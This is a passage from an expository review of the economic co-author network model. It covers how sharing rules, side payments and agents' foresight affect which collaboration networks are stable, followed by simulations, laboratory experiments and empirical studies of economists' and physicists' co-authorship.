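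Equal shares also make agents leave dense networks. The four steps that turned two pairs into the complete network now run backwards, because each cut raises everyone's share:

| Network of four agents | Total | Share of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 9.33 | 2.33 |
| Ring with one diagonal | 9.56 | 2.39 |
| Ring | 10 | 2.5 |
| Path | 10.5 | 2.63 |
| Two pairs | 12 | 3 |

No component of three or more agents is stable under this rule. If both agents in the component's lowest-synergy link have other projects, cutting that link raises total output, by Li and Yang's result. If the component stays in one piece, everyone's share rises. If it splits, output per member rises in at least one part, and the agent on that side gains by cutting. If one of the two agents has no other project, the component must be a star, because any link from the other agent to a busier partner would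 have even less synergy. A star of m agents gives each of them 2 + 2/m, so the central agent gains by dropping a partner.

For an even number of researchers, separate pairs are therefore the only stable network. They are also stable against changes by larger groups, since no component produces more than 3 per member. *Strongly Stable Networks*, by Jackson and Anne van den Nouweland, shows more generally that when components split their output equally and some networks are stable against changes by any group, those networks are exactly the efficient ones.

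When output is shared equally and the number of researchers is odd, the efficient network is not stable. It includes a path of three in which each agent gets 8/3, so the middle agent cuts a link to get 3 in a pair. The stable network then consists of pairs and one idle researcher. With three researchers, its total output is 6, less than the 7.5 of the triangle that forms without sharing. Dividing the path's output differently can fix this. The middle agent must get at least 3, and the agents at the ends must get at least 2.5 each, or they would link to each other and form a triangle. These amounts add up to exactly 8, the path's output, so no other division works. If paths of three divide their output this way and all other components split theirs equally, the efficient network is stable for any odd number of researchers.

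The rule requires output that people can pool and divide. A laboratory can pool and divide grant money or bonuses, but reputation is harder to share. To compensate A for their joint project, B and C would have to give A credit for work that A did not do.

### Equal shares for everybody

If all agents get an equal share of the whole network's output, each gains exactly when the group does, so every efficient network is stable. Jackson and Wolinsky showed that equal sharing is essentially the only rule that guarantees this. They considered anonymous rules under which the division in one network does not depend on what a network with one more link would produce. If such a rule makes all efficient networks stable whenever output depends only on the network's shape, it must split the output of efficient networks equally among everyone.

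The rule violates component balance. If A and B work together while C and D do nothing, each of the four gets 1.5, although A and B produced all 6. A and B would do better to leave, so somebody must be able to stop them, as a government or a university can when the output is money. In the model, C and D always want to work because their time has no other use, but real people guaranteed an equal share might not.

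Even this rule doesn't ensure that the efficient network forms. Four researchers in a star have a total output of 10. Cutting a link lowers it to 8, and adding one lowers it to 9.83, so the star is stable and each researcher gets 2.5. Moving to two pairs would give everyone 3 but would require several changes at once.

### Bargaining over the gains

Researchers might instead bargain over the output. Jackson and Wolinsky studied a rule with equal bargaining power, under which cutting a link would change both of its agents' payoffs by the same amount. This condition and component balance together determine every agent's share. The shares are a version of the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's gains according to what each member adds.

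The shares in small networks determine those in larger ones, because cutting a link must lower both partners' shares by the same amount. In a pair, each agent gets 3. On the path A–B–C, cutting A–B would leave A with 0 and B with 3, so B must get 3 more than A. Of the total of 8, B gets 4.67, and A and C get 1.67 each. If D then joins C to make a path of four, cutting A–B would leave A with 0 and B at the end of a path of three, with 1.67, so B must get 1.67 more than A. Of the total of 10.5, B and C get 3.46 each, and A and D get 1.79 each.

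Two researchers from different pairs thus gain 0.46 each by linking, compared with 0.25 in the original model. A now depends on B, who can claim a larger share because B has another partner. For four researchers, the complete network is again the only stable one under this rule.

Agents may form links that add nothing to the total because the links improve their bargaining position. Jackson distinguished this source of inefficiency from externalities and proved that it is widespread. If the benefits of a network depend only on its shape and never fall when links are added, then at some cost of links, every stable network under this rule contains a smaller network that would be better for everyone.

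A firm can prefer a less productive network for a similar reason. Jackson and Wolinsky applied the connections model to three workers who bargain over wages. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the path produces 1.3 and the triangle 1.2. But the firm's profit is 0.39 with the path and 0.40 with the triangle, because the middle worker has a strong bargaining position in the path but not in the triangle.

### Payments between the two who link

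Payments can also change which links form. Jackson and Wolinsky considered a version of pairwise stability in which the two agents who form a link may pay each other, so a link forms whenever it raises their combined payoff. The pairs are still unstable under this version, since B and C together gain 0.5 by linking.

Such payments make the outcome worse. A clique of four and a pair can exist side by side without them, but if payments are allowed, a member of the clique who links to a member of the pair gains 0.54 and can easily compensate the other for a loss of 0.125. Payments can likewise bring about a link between any two cliques in a network that is stable without them, so only the complete network remains stable. Six researchers would then produce 13.2 in total instead of 15.33.

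The impossibility theorem is also stronger when agents can make such payments. Jackson and Wolinsky proved that no component-balanced rule, anonymous or not, can then always protect an efficient network from changes that lead to an inefficient one.

### Payments from those who lose

Bloch and Jackson (2007), in *The formation of networks with transfers among players*, compared different kinds of payment. In their basic game, all agents simultaneously name an amount that they offer or demand for each of their possible links. A link forms if the offers cover the demands. They then extended the game in three ways:

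- Agents can subsidise links between other people.
- Payments can depend on the whole network that forms, and not only on a single link.
- Agents can pay others not to form a link.

The basic game is sometimes enough to support the efficient network. In the three-person connections model with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, that network is a path with B in the middle, but it is not stable without payments because B loses 0.1 on each link. If A and C each pay B 0.1, B breaks even and the other two still gain 0.05 each.

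The co-author model needs more. Its working-paper version, Bloch and Jackson (2004), *The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players*, lists it as an example of negative externalities, which require payments for not linking. When B and C link, A and D lose 1 each. They would therefore pay up to 2 together to prevent a link that is worth only 0.5 to B and C. Such payments could also dismantle the complete network, one project at a time:

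| Change | Combined loss of the two who end their project | Combined gain of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network to ring with one diagonal | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Ring with one diagonal to ring | 0.56 | 1 |
| Ring to path | 1 | 1.5 |
| Path to two pairs | 0.5 | 2 |

At every step, the people who gain can compensate those who end their project. A link affects only the two agents in it and their existing partners, so payments between partners are enough. If all these payments are possible, a single link forms or ends exactly when that raises total output. In Morrill's models, which have no synergy, payments between partners make the stable and efficient networks coincide. With synergy, the process can still stop at a star of four, which is inefficient.

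To get from the star to two pairs, the central agent must drop two partners, who then start a project together. The central agent loses 2, while the other three gain 1.33 each. They can compensate the central agent, but only if the payment depends on the whole set of changes. This is why Bloch and Jackson let payments depend on the whole network. Such contracts would be hard to write, because agents in their game name separate payments for every possible network, and even four agents can form 64 networks.

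A much simpler arrangement is an exclusivity agreement, under which anyone who takes on a new partner must compensate their old partners for the harm. B and C would together owe 2 for a link that gains them 0.5, so the pairs would stay separate. The agreement would still allow useful projects. Among three researchers, an idle one could join a pair, because the two who link gain more than they owe. The two ends of the resulting path would owe more than they gain by linking to each other, so no triangle would form. The agreement would not break up a network that is already dense, because it gives nobody a reason to end a project.

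Researchers may lack even this contract. Dilution makes a paper slower or weaker, but it would be hard to prove to a court or a dean that a colleague's new project was the cause. Time spent on a project is hard to observe, and two people can discuss an idea for months before anyone else knows they are collaborating. If people were paid not to work together, they could also threaten to start projects just to collect the money.

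### Patience instead of payments

Agents who expect to deal with each other for a long time may not need payments. *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents* (2015) proves that agents can sustain any network that gives everyone a positive payoff, provided they are patient enough and can monitor one another closely enough. The paper applies this theorem to the connections model, but the idea can also be illustrated with four co-authors.

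Suppose that the payoffs recur every year, and that all four will work with one another permanently if anyone starts a project outside their pair. By linking, B and C would each gain 0.25 in the first year (3.25 instead of 3) and lose 0.67 in every later year (2.33 instead of 3). Linking leaves them worse off overall if they value next year's output at more than about 27% of this year's, as most researchers with secure jobs probably do. A doctoral student who will leave the group in a few months has much less to lose. In a large group, the threat also requires many people to notice a new project and respond to it, including those whose own partners did nothing wrong.

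## Networks built step by step, in computation and in the laboratory

Ten researchers could end up in a single clique or in a clique of eight beside a separate pair, since both networks are stable. Which one they reach depends on how links form and end over time, and on how far ahead people look when they make or end them.

### Improving paths

The economists Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts published the standard description of this process in 2002. An improving path is a sequence of networks in which each network differs from the one before by a single link, and each change immediately benefits the people who make it. The rules for who must agree and who must gain are the same as in pairwise stability, so a network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leads out of it. The four steps that turned two pairs into the complete network form an improving path.

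In groups of up to five agents, all improving paths lead to the complete network. An agent turns down a newcomer only if the newcomer is much busier than the agent's present partners, and differences that large cannot arise in such a small group. Checking the possible degrees shows that any two unlinked agents would agree to a project and that nobody gains by ending one.

Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation*, simulated the process for three to eight agents. Groups of these sizes can form 13,595 networks of different shapes, and the simulation started five times from each. In each round, the computer picked pairs of agents at random until it found two who wanted to change their link. A run ended when no such pair was left. Every run with up to five agents ended in the complete network, as did 99% of runs with six to eight. The rest ended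 with one linked pair separate from a clique of all the other agents.

Runs with eight agents took 14 changes on average. That is also the number of links missing from the average starting network, so the agents hardly ever cut a link.

The simulation started equally often from every shape, so these percentages are not the chances for a group that begins with no links. A separate pair rarely survives because, among six agents, each member of the pair accepts a project with anyone who has two projects or fewer. The pair stays apart only if neither member meets such a person before the other four have completed all six of their links.

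### Rare mistakes

Jackson and Watts then let agents make mistakes. In each period, two randomly chosen agents decide whether to have a link, and with a small probability ε they do the opposite of what they want. The process never settles permanently, but when ε is tiny it spends nearly all its time in a few networks. A network is stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends in it does not fall to zero as ε does.

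Hokari, Iimura and Uchida (2006), in *Pairwise stable and stochastically stable networks in the four-person co-author model*, applied both tests to groups of four. The long-run share of each network can be calculated exactly for four agents, because they want every possible link in every network. Whenever a pair comes up, it is linked afterwards with probability 1 − ε, whatever the other agents are doing. In the long run, each of the six links therefore exists a fraction 1 − ε of the time, independently of the others, and the complete network exists a fraction (1 − ε)^6 of the time. If agents err once in a hundred decisions, the complete network exists 94% of the time, and two separate pairs appear in about three periods out of every hundred million. As ε shrinks, the complete network's share approaches 100%, so it is the only stochastically stable network.

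With six agents there are two kinds of stable network, and which one is selected depends on how many mistakes it takes to get from each to the other.

- From a clique of four beside a pair, one mistake is enough. Suppose that a member of the pair wrongly accepts a project with someone in the clique. They might end it again. But if a second member of the clique proposes a project first, that project makes up for the loss, as an earlier section showed. Further links then benefit everyone who forms them, until the network is complete.
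- From the complete network, at least four mistakes are necessary. In a group of six, agents gain by cutting a link only if they have a partner who works with nobody else. Everyone in the complete network has five projects, so somebody must first lose four of them by mistake.

When mistakes are rare, four mistakes are far less likely than one, so the complete network is again the only stochastically stable network. The network with separate groups of four and two is pairwise stable but almost never appears in the long run.

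Counting mistakes takes a lot of work when there are many stable networks. Tercieux and Vannetelbosch (2004), in *A Characterization of Stochastically Stable Networks*, offer a shortcut, a stricter version of pairwise stability with an adjustable parameter p. If a network passes this test at p = 1/2, it is the only one that does and the only stochastically stable network.

Tambayong (2007), in *Dynamics of Network Formation Processes in the Co-Author Model*, simulated the model with limited observation, varying the number of agents and the probability that any two of them were linked at the start. One simulation result agreed with an equilibrium that Tambayong had derived mathematically, but other equilibria were also possible. The network's behaviour also became more predictable as the group grew, which Tambayong contrasted with the idea that larger systems are more complex. This fits the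 square rule for clique sizes, under which nearly everyone in a large group belongs to the same clique in any stable network. Tambayong (2011), in *Boolean Network and Simmelian Tie in the Co-Author Model*, later treated the model as one of strategic alliances. A Boolean network consists of units that are either on or off, and a Simmelian tie is a link between two people who also share a third partner.

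### Agents who foresee where a path leads

On an improving path, agents respond only to the next step. Jean-Jacques Herings, Ana Mauleon and Vincent Vannetelbosch worked in 2009 with the opposite assumption, that agents care only about where the path ends. A farsighted improving path is again a sequence of one-link changes, but the agents who make each change compare the network they are in with the last network on the path:

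- An agent may cut a link if they prefer the last network to the present one.
- Two agents may form a link if one of them prefers the last network to the present one and the other likes it at least as much.

What they get in between doesn't matter, on the assumption that the group passes through the intermediate networks quickly.

Such agents can leave the complete network. Number four agents 1 to 4, and let the destination be two pairs, 1–2 and 3–4, where everyone gets 3. The path takes six steps:

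| Step | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the step | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 1–3 | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | Agent 1 |
| Cut 2–4 | 2, 2.78, 2, 2.78 | Agent 2 |
| Cut 1–4 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | Agent 1 |
| Cut 3–4 | 2, 3.25, 3.25, 2 | Agent 4 |
| Cut 2–3 | 2, 4, 2, 0 | Agent 3 |
| Form 3–4 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | Agents 3 and 4 |

Everyone who acts has a payoff below 3 at that moment, so each prefers the final network. At the fourth step, the remaining obstacle is the link between agents 2 and 3, who get 3.25 each and don't want to end it. Agent 4 therefore takes the odd step of giving up their only project, with agent 3. This lowers agent 3's payoff to 2, which gives agent 3 a reason to leave agent 2 and start again with agent 4.

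Agent 4 takes a risk here, because once agent 4 is idle, agent 3 could resume their joint project while keeping the one with agent 2. That would restore agent 3's payoff of 3.25 and agent 4's payoff of 2. The definition requires only that people who move prefer the end of the path to where they are, even if another move would be better for them.

The same looseness makes it hard for any network to count as stable. Under a definition that Jackson used in his textbook, a network is farsightedly stable if no farsighted improving path leads out of it. None of the 64 networks of four agents is stable in this sense. Four agents can form two pairs in three ways, and from every other network a farsighted improving path leads to one of these three. A one-step path leads out of two pairs, because two agents from different pairs each get 3.25 if they link and nothing else happens.

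Theorists therefore look for sets of networks that are stable together. The set of three pairings is a good candidate. Every other network leads to one of the pairings, and two agents who link across pairs can expect to end up back at a payoff of 3 each, no more than they had before. On this view, foresight resolves the conflict between stability and efficiency, at least for four people who all see six steps ahead and trust one another to follow the path.

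### Agents who look two or three steps ahead

Morbitzer and colleagues thought this was too much to expect, especially in larger groups. They relied on experiments with a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. Perfect reasoners would all choose 0, but people tend to think about two steps ahead. Their paper analyzes the exact 1996 co-author payoffs with agents of this kind.

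An agent who looks two steps ahead works out which changes others might make after a change it is considering, assuming that they look only one step ahead. An agent who looks three steps ahead assumes that the others look two. Since several changes could follow, agents also need a rule for comparing the possible outcomes. Morbitzer and colleagues tried three rules, in which agents consider only the worst outcome, only the best, or the average.

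Suppose again that there are two pairs, A–B and C–D. If B and C link, three further links are possible. A link between A and D would give B a utility of 2.5, one between A and C would give B 2.25, and one between B and D would give B 3.67. The average is 2.81, less than the 3 that B has in the original pair, and the same is true for C. B and C therefore stay in their pairs if they judge the link by its average or worst outcome, and form it if they judge by the best.

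B and C are less cautious in larger groups. With a third pair, E–F, eleven links could follow the one between B and C. Some of them involve only people who don't work with B, and others give B another partner. B's average is now 3.02, slightly more than 3, so B and C link and the pairs start to break up. The more people there are, the less likely it is that the next change will be the one that hurts B and C.

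The simulations show the same pattern. The table gives the share of runs that ended in the complete network when agents went by the average:

| Agents | Looking one step ahead | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 51% | 16% |
| 5 | 100% | 89% | 27% |
| 6 | 99% | 93% | 32% |
| 7 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 8 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Morbitzer and colleagues concluded that limited foresight can overcome the conflict between stability and efficiency if the group is small enough. The benefit seems more modest in their own results, because a group can avoid the complete network without reaching a good one. With three agents, the other half of the runs ended with one pair and one idle researcher. The pair refuses to link with the third researcher because they foresee the triangle, which would be worse for them. Total utility is then only 6, compared with 7.5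 in the triangle that short-sighted agents form.

With four agents who look three steps ahead, 27% of the runs ended in two pairs and another 27% in a ring. In 29%, three agents formed a triangle and left out the fourth, for a total payoff of 7.5. The average total payoff, weighted by how often each final network appeared, was 9.33 for agents who look one step ahead, about 9.9 for two steps and about 9.7 for three, compared with 12 for two pairs. Each average comes from only 55 runs, but there is no sign that a third step of foresight helps.

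With six agents who look three steps ahead, the most common result was a network in which everyone works with four of the other five. Each agent gets 2.25 in this network, slightly more than the 2.2 in the complete network. Runs ended in three separate pairs only if they had started that way.

Limited foresight also does little to help a group that already has too many links. When agents looked two steps ahead and went by the average, every run that started with more than about 70% of the possible links ended in the complete network. The way out for four agents takes six steps, so people who look two or three steps ahead don't see where it leads.

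The agents' attitude to risk mattered as much as the number of steps they looked ahead. Agents who fear the worst are reluctant to change anything, so 981 of the 12,346 possible network shapes are stable when eight of them look three steps ahead. Agents who hope for the best keep rearranging their links. Eight of them looking two steps ahead made 468 changes on average before stopping, almost always at the complete network.

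### Experiments with co-author payoffs

Some researchers have let people play the co-author game for money. In the largest such study, *Individual Choices in Dynamic Networks*, van Dolder and Buskens (2014) ran 16 sessions in Utrecht with 205 participants, most of them students. The 9 to 15 people in each session sat in separate cubicles and saw the whole network on a screen, with everybody's current earnings. They proposed a link by clicking on another person, who could accept by clicking back. Either of them could end the link at any time.

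Participants played two versions of the co-author game, one with no link fee and one with a fee of 0.3, and two versions of the connections game. Each version had a practice round and then two paid rounds of five minutes, in which earnings accumulated by the second. The payoffs were 20 times those of the model, in points worth one euro cent each. Without a fee, participants in a group of twelve would each have earned 60 points a minute in separate pairs and about 42 in the complete network.

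With the fee, pairs are stable, but van Dolder and Buskens did not expect large groups to form them. In their simulations, agents added and cut links in random order and very rarely ended up in pairs.

The researchers designed the experiment to study individual choices. Whenever a participant made or ended a link, they checked whether the change survived the next second or so, assuming that people undo changes they dislike. They then used a statistical model to estimate what made people keep a link. In both versions, people favoured links that raised their own payoff and, less strongly, links that were better for the rest of the group. Without the fee, the coefficient was 4.54 for a participant's own payoff and 1.85 for everyone else's. With the fee, the coefficients were 2.81 and 0.30.

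This could be kindness, but van Dolder and Buskens found little support for that. They measured kindness separately by having each participant choose 24 times between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. People who were generous in that task did not consistently care more about others in the network. The weight participants gave to other people's payoffs varied more clearly with the order of the games. Those who met a co-author version first gave no weight to others' payoffs, or a negative weight if there was a fee. Those who had already played other network games gave them a positive weight.

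Van Dolder and Buskens suggest that people had learned to look ahead. In the co-author game, a link that hurts others tends to hurt its makers later, so someone who has seen a network fill up has a selfish reason to hold back from adding links. The experiment can't fully separate learning to look ahead from other effects of practice, but it is evidence against the assumption that people consider only the next step.

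That does not show how close groups came to forming separate pairs. Morbitzer and colleagues cite a 2008 discussion paper by the same two researchers as evidence that efficient networks can emerge when people play the co-author game in the laboratory. Van Dolder and Buskens (2017) have made the data from the 16 sessions freely available.

People did reach the efficient network in a much smaller study. In the doctoral thesis *Networks in Science*, Togni (2012) reports a pilot with 16 postgraduate students in Nottingham, in four groups of four. Each player had six hours to divide among up to three projects, and two players who worked only with each other earned 18 points each. The players first thought alone and then discussed the choice openly for ten minutes. Starting from no links, all four groups chose to form two pairs. Togni followed the design of a 2002 pilot by the economist Paolo Vanin,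 in which every group that played the co-author game also reached the efficient network.

Togni then gave each group five networks in turn and let the players change them after five minutes of discussion. Three groups chose two pairs every time. The fourth was less consistent:

| Starting network | What the fourth group chose |
|---|---|
| Star | No agreement |
| Complete network | Two pairs |
| Ring | One pair, with two players idle |
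| Path | Ring |
| Two pairs | Two pairs |

In 17 of the 20 cases the players ended in two pairs, and all four groups that started from the complete network did so. Pairwise stability predicts the opposite, but the rules differed from the model's. The players talked until they had a joint plan, and a group that failed to agree got nothing. This made it easy for four people to make several changes together, which pairwise stability rules out.

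The stakes were also low, since Togni paid one randomly chosen player per session at 30 pence a point, or £5.40 for a member of a pair. Togni calls the sample too small for systematic conclusions. The two studies suggest that communication matters a great deal, but they differ in group size, rules and payment, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Nobody seems to have run the co-author game with and without discussion, in groups of different sizes, while keeping the rules and payoffs the same.

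### Experiments with other payoffs

Two experiments with other payoffs bear on parts of the question. In *Myopic or Farsighted?* (2011), Mantovani, Kirchsteiger and colleagues directly tested whether people who form networks look ahead. They used a game in which short-sighted and farsighted stability both make clear predictions, while other theories of behaviour make none. The 2016 published version is titled *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, which points to the middle ground that Morbitzer and colleagues assumed. The game is a good test of foresight in general, but it can't show whether people would look far enough ahead to keep co-author pairs separate, because how far they need to look depends on the payoffs.

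Horvath (2024), in *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, studied collaboration in which links help other people. In this online experiment, groups of five or nine people made decisions for 30 periods. In each period they chose how much effort to make and whom to link to. Player i's payoff was

θx_i − (β/2)x_i² + λx_i × (the sum of the partners' efforts) − κ × (the number of links i started)

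Here x_i is i's effort, and θ, β, λ and κ are positive constants. The first two terms are the benefit and cost of i's own effort. The third is the benefit of working with others, which grows when either partner works harder, and the last is the cost of starting links. The model does not limit anyone's time, so a partner who takes on another project does not neglect the old ones. The complete network is therefore best for the group, unlike in the co-author model.

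The groups formed too few links, only about 60–80% of those possible, and groups of nine never formed an equilibrium network. People worked harder than the theory predicted for the networks they had, but they earned only about 65% of what they could have earned in the complete network in the smaller groups, and 34% in the comparable larger ones. Neither lowering the cost of links nor showing people exactly what each link would have earned them significantly increased the number of links. Horvath found that participants linked to those who made the most effort and passed over the rest, even when linking to the others would have raised their earnings.

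Horvath's rules also differ from the co-author model's because they let one person start a link without the other's consent. The experiment can't show whether people form too many links when links do harm, but it suggests caution in interpreting an experiment that tests this. If people tend to pick a few attractive partners and ignore the rest, a co-author experiment could produce a sparse network even though nobody in it looked ahead or considered the harm to others.

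## What records of real co-authorship show

Researchers choose co-authors for months or years, whereas the students in the laboratory chose partners for a few minutes and for small sums. Publication databases record who wrote with whom, so economists can compare real networks with the separate cliques of very unequal size that the co-author model predicts. They can also look for dilution by checking whether researchers produce less when their partners take on more projects.

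### Economists form linked stars

*Economics: An Emerging Small World?* (Goyal, van der Leij and Moraga-González, 2006) maps co-authorship among economists from 1970 to 1999 using EconLit, the American Economic Association's bibliography of journal articles. It treats each decade as a separate network and links two economists if they published at least one paper together in that decade.

The number of economists grew by about 140% from the 1970s to the 1990s, but the network became more connected. The largest component grew from about 5,200 members, 15% of the total, to more than 33,000, about 40%. In that last decade its members had only three co-authors on average, yet the average distance between two of them was 9.47 steps.

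In the co-author model, most researchers also belong to one large component, but it is a clique, so each of 33,000 members would have almost 33,000 co-authors. In the 1990s network, only 15.7% of the pairs who shared a co-author had written together, compared with 100% in a clique. The best-connected economist had more than 50 co-authors, and only 2% of the possible pairs of those co-authors had written together.

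Goyal and colleagues call such people stars and describe economics as a collection of linked stars. The stars hold the network together, because removing the best-connected 5% of economists would shrink the largest component of the 1990s from over 40% of the network to less than 1%.

A fee per link can make a star stable, but if all researchers are alike, it can't explain linked stars of this size in such a sparse network. A partner of the top economist who also works with somebody else gets at most 1/50 of the top economist's time, and would end their joint project if the fee were above 0.02. But with a fee of 0.02 or less, any two economists with the same number of co-authors, up to six, would gain by working together. Most economists have fewer than six co-authors, so the network would fill with links that are absent from the data.

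Goyal and colleagues therefore built a different model, in which some researchers have better ideas than others. A paper needs ideas and routine work, and everyone can do both, but the paper's quality depends on the ideas. Institutions reward only papers above a certain quality and give some credit for joint work. Each additional paper in a research area takes more effort than the last, and so does each additional co-author. Linked stars then arise in equilibrium, because well-connected researchers work with poorly connected ones. Someone with many good ideas can use partners who do routine work, and those partners get their names on papers good enough to be rewarded.

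In this model, the number of co-authors rises when communication becomes cheaper or joint papers earn more credit, which fits the historical trend. Goyal and colleagues found that growth in the average number of co-authors was the main reason the largest component grew and distances shrank. The economists Rosenblat and Mobius, who studied eight journals, instead attributed the shorter distances to a change in who works with whom.

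The shape of the network also depends on the period it covers. In *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation*, Dano, Graham and Sbai Sassi (2026) looked at single years from 1996 to 1999, using EconLit data on 56,156 authors. In any one year, between 73% and 78% of them had no co-author, and the others had about 1.6 each. The largest connected group never had more than about 135 people. These small, scattered groups look more like the model's efficient network of separate pairs than like its stable ones. A ten-year network includes collaborations that happened one after another, whereas a link in the model is a project that competes for time with a researcher's other current projects. The linked stars are therefore weaker evidence about dilution than they seem.

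### Shared partners and shared interests

In the one-year networks, if two economists have a co-author in common, the chance that they have also written together is about one half. Dano and colleagues asked whether a shared co-author makes two people more likely to collaborate, or whether all three work together because they have something else in common, such as a topic. Network researchers call the tendency of similar people to link homophily.

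In their model, authors i and j write together in year t if

α × (1 if they wrote together the year before) + β × (number of co-authors they shared the year before) + A_ij ≥ U_ijt

A_ij measures how well researchers i and j suit each other, and it can take any value but stays constant over time. U_ijt is a random shock. A positive β means that shared partners encourage collaboration.

The sample has about 1.6 billion possible pairs, far too many to estimate a separate A_ij for each. Dano and colleagues instead looked for pairs and small groups whose links changed between the two middle years, and compared what happened with the same events in reverse order. Both orders involve the same people, so A_ij cancels out and the comparison depends only on α and β.

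Their estimates of β lie between −0.51 and −0.66, depending on the size of the groups they included. At −0.51, each shared co-author cuts the odds of a joint paper in the following year by about 40%. They therefore concluded that most of the clustering comes from homophily, not from a preference for working with a partner's partners. Lasting similarity also explains much of why co-authors stay together. The estimate of α falls from 2.80 in a simple model that ignores A_ij to between 0.25 and 0.36 when A_ij is taken into account.

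Hsieh, König and colleagues (2020), in *Collaboration in Bipartite Networks, with an Application to Coauthorship Networks*, found an apparently opposite result. In their statistical model of who joins which project, sharing a co-author with someone already on the project had the largest positive coefficient of the characteristics they considered. But their model has no counterpart to A_ij, so the coefficient may also reflect lasting similarity.

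Neither estimate directly tests the co-author model, because the model's agents care only how busy a partner is, not whether they share other partners. Dano and colleagues' equation does not include how busy people are. Two authors with a shared co-author each had at least one project in the previous year, so some of the negative β might reflect a lack of time.

Dano and colleagues call their exercise a "proof-of-concept" and doubt that their model describes how researchers choose collaborators. Many of the triangles in their data come from single papers by three authors, and such trios are less likely than pairs to write together again.

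### When partners take on other work

Boncinelli and colleagues, whose model of teams was described earlier, began by examining the careers of about 24,000 physicists who started publishing in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1960 and 1990 and continued for at least 25 years. Over a career, the number of projects stays level or rises slightly, while the number of collaborators grows. Papers and citations both fall if each paper's credit is divided among its authors. They suggest that physicists give less time to each project as they take on more, which hurts their collaborators.

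The pattern fits dilution, but larger teams alone could also produce it. If a physicist writes two papers a year, at first with one co-author and later with three, this measure falls from one paper a year to half a paper, even if the work on each paper is the same. The average team was growing, and the physicists were also getting older.

Ductor (2015), in *Does Co-authorship Lead to Higher Academic Productivity?*, came closer to measuring the effect of busy partners. The sample consists of 37,783 economists who published regularly between 1980 and 2011. Ductor measured an economist's output by adding up

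(relative length × journal quality) / number of authors

over all their papers in a five-year period. The long period allows for publication delays, which average between 9 and 29 months depending on the journal. Ductor then related changes in each economist's output to changes in the share of their papers that were joint. To measure how busy their partners were, Ductor used the average number of papers that these partners had published without them.

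A simple comparison can mislead because people choose when to collaborate. Economists may write up their best ideas alone and accept joint projects when they have few ideas, which would make joint work look harmful. Ductor therefore looked for differences in collaboration that did not depend on the quality of an economist's current ideas. An economist's past co-authors have other co-authors, who are likely future partners if they work on similar topics. Ductor used the earlier overlap in topics as an instrument, which means using it to predict changes in collaboration and then estimating the effect of only the predicted part.

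| Effect on the logarithm of (output + 1) | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Going from no joint papers to only joint papers | −0.179 | +1.717 |
| One more paper by the average partner without the economist | +0.004 | −0.029 |

In the estimates that use the instrument, joint work considerably raises an economist's own output, even though each paper's credit is divided among its authors. Output falls when partners are busier. One more outside paper per partner over five years reduces output plus one by about 2.8%. The reduction is larger for economists whose first publication was in the best quarter (−0.028) than for those whose first publication was in the weakest quarter (−0.013). Ductor calls this effect a congestion externality and traces the idea to Jackson and Wolinsky.

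The estimate is the most direct evidence of dilution in these studies, but it has weaknesses. Its sign depends on the instrument, which predicts how much an economist collaborates, not how busy the partners are. Ductor also held constant the quality-adjusted output that partners produced elsewhere. The estimate of −0.029 therefore compares partners with the same output spread over more or fewer papers, which is not quite the same as comparing busy partners with idle ones. Busy partners may also pass on useful ideas from their other projects, so the estimate is a net effect.

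The large benefit of collaboration is consistent with the co-author model, where the losses fall on the collaborators' existing partners. A study that measures only the effects on the collaborators themselves would miss those losses. Ductor suggests that researchers may collaborate too little, because coordination takes effort and they can't be sure how able or hard-working a new partner will be. The estimates can't show whether these obstacles matter more than the harm to existing partners.

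Studies also disagree on whether co-authorship raises productivity, lowers it or makes no significant difference, according to the literature summary in *Networks And Productivity* (2024).

### Estimating the cost of a second project

Hsieh and colleagues tried to estimate the mechanism. They used RePEc, an online database in which economists register their own publications, and studied 3,589 papers that first appeared as working papers between 2010 and 2012, written by 2,421 authors. They measured a paper's output by its citations, giving more weight to citations in influential journals.

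In their model, each author chooses how much effort to put into each project. The output of a project with two authors is

α_1 e_1 + α_2 e_2 + λ e_1 e_2

where e_1 and e_2 are the authors' efforts, α_1 and α_2 are their abilities, and λ measures how much one author's effort makes the other's more productive. The cost of effort for an author with two projects is

½ (e² + f² + 2φ e f)

where e and f are the efforts on the two projects. The parameter φ measures how far the projects compete. If φ is 0, work on one does not make work on the other harder. If φ is 1, only total effort matters, so the projects compete fully.

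Nobody observes effort, so Hsieh and colleagues replaced it with the effort that authors would choose in equilibrium and fitted the result to the citation data. They also accounted for able researchers joining more projects and promising projects attracting more selective teams. This gave estimates of 0.096 for λ and 0.145 for φ, both clearly above zero. When they ignored how people choose projects, the estimate of φ fell to 0.025, which is not distinguishable from zero. Able people tend to have many projects and write highly cited papers, which hides the drawback of dividing their effort.

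Hsieh and colleagues did not calculate how one more link affects everyone else, but their estimates can be used to do so. Suppose there are two pairs, A–B and C–D, whose members are equally able, and B and C start a project together. The percentages below don't depend on how able the four are.

| Effect of a project between B and C | Co-author model | Model of Hsieh and colleagues, with their estimates |
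|---|---|---|
| Time or effort that B gives to the project with A | −50% | −13% |
| Payoff of B and of C | +8% | +80% |
| Payoff of A and of D | −33% | −9% |
| Total payoff | −12.5% | +36% |

The old partners lose in both models, but in the estimated one their loss is small compared with the gain to B and C. This is mainly because B and C increase their total effort by 73%, whereas in the 1996 model it can't rise. If these estimates are right, four equally able economists would do better as a group with the extra project than in separate pairs.

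The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that people can always work more at a steadily rising cost, that a second project is as promising as the first, and that everyone gets full credit for each paper, as in the co-author model. The data come from three years and cannot show whether someone with ten projects could still find so much extra time. Real networks are over-connected if the harm to existing partners exceeds what new projects add, but none of these studies measures both directly.

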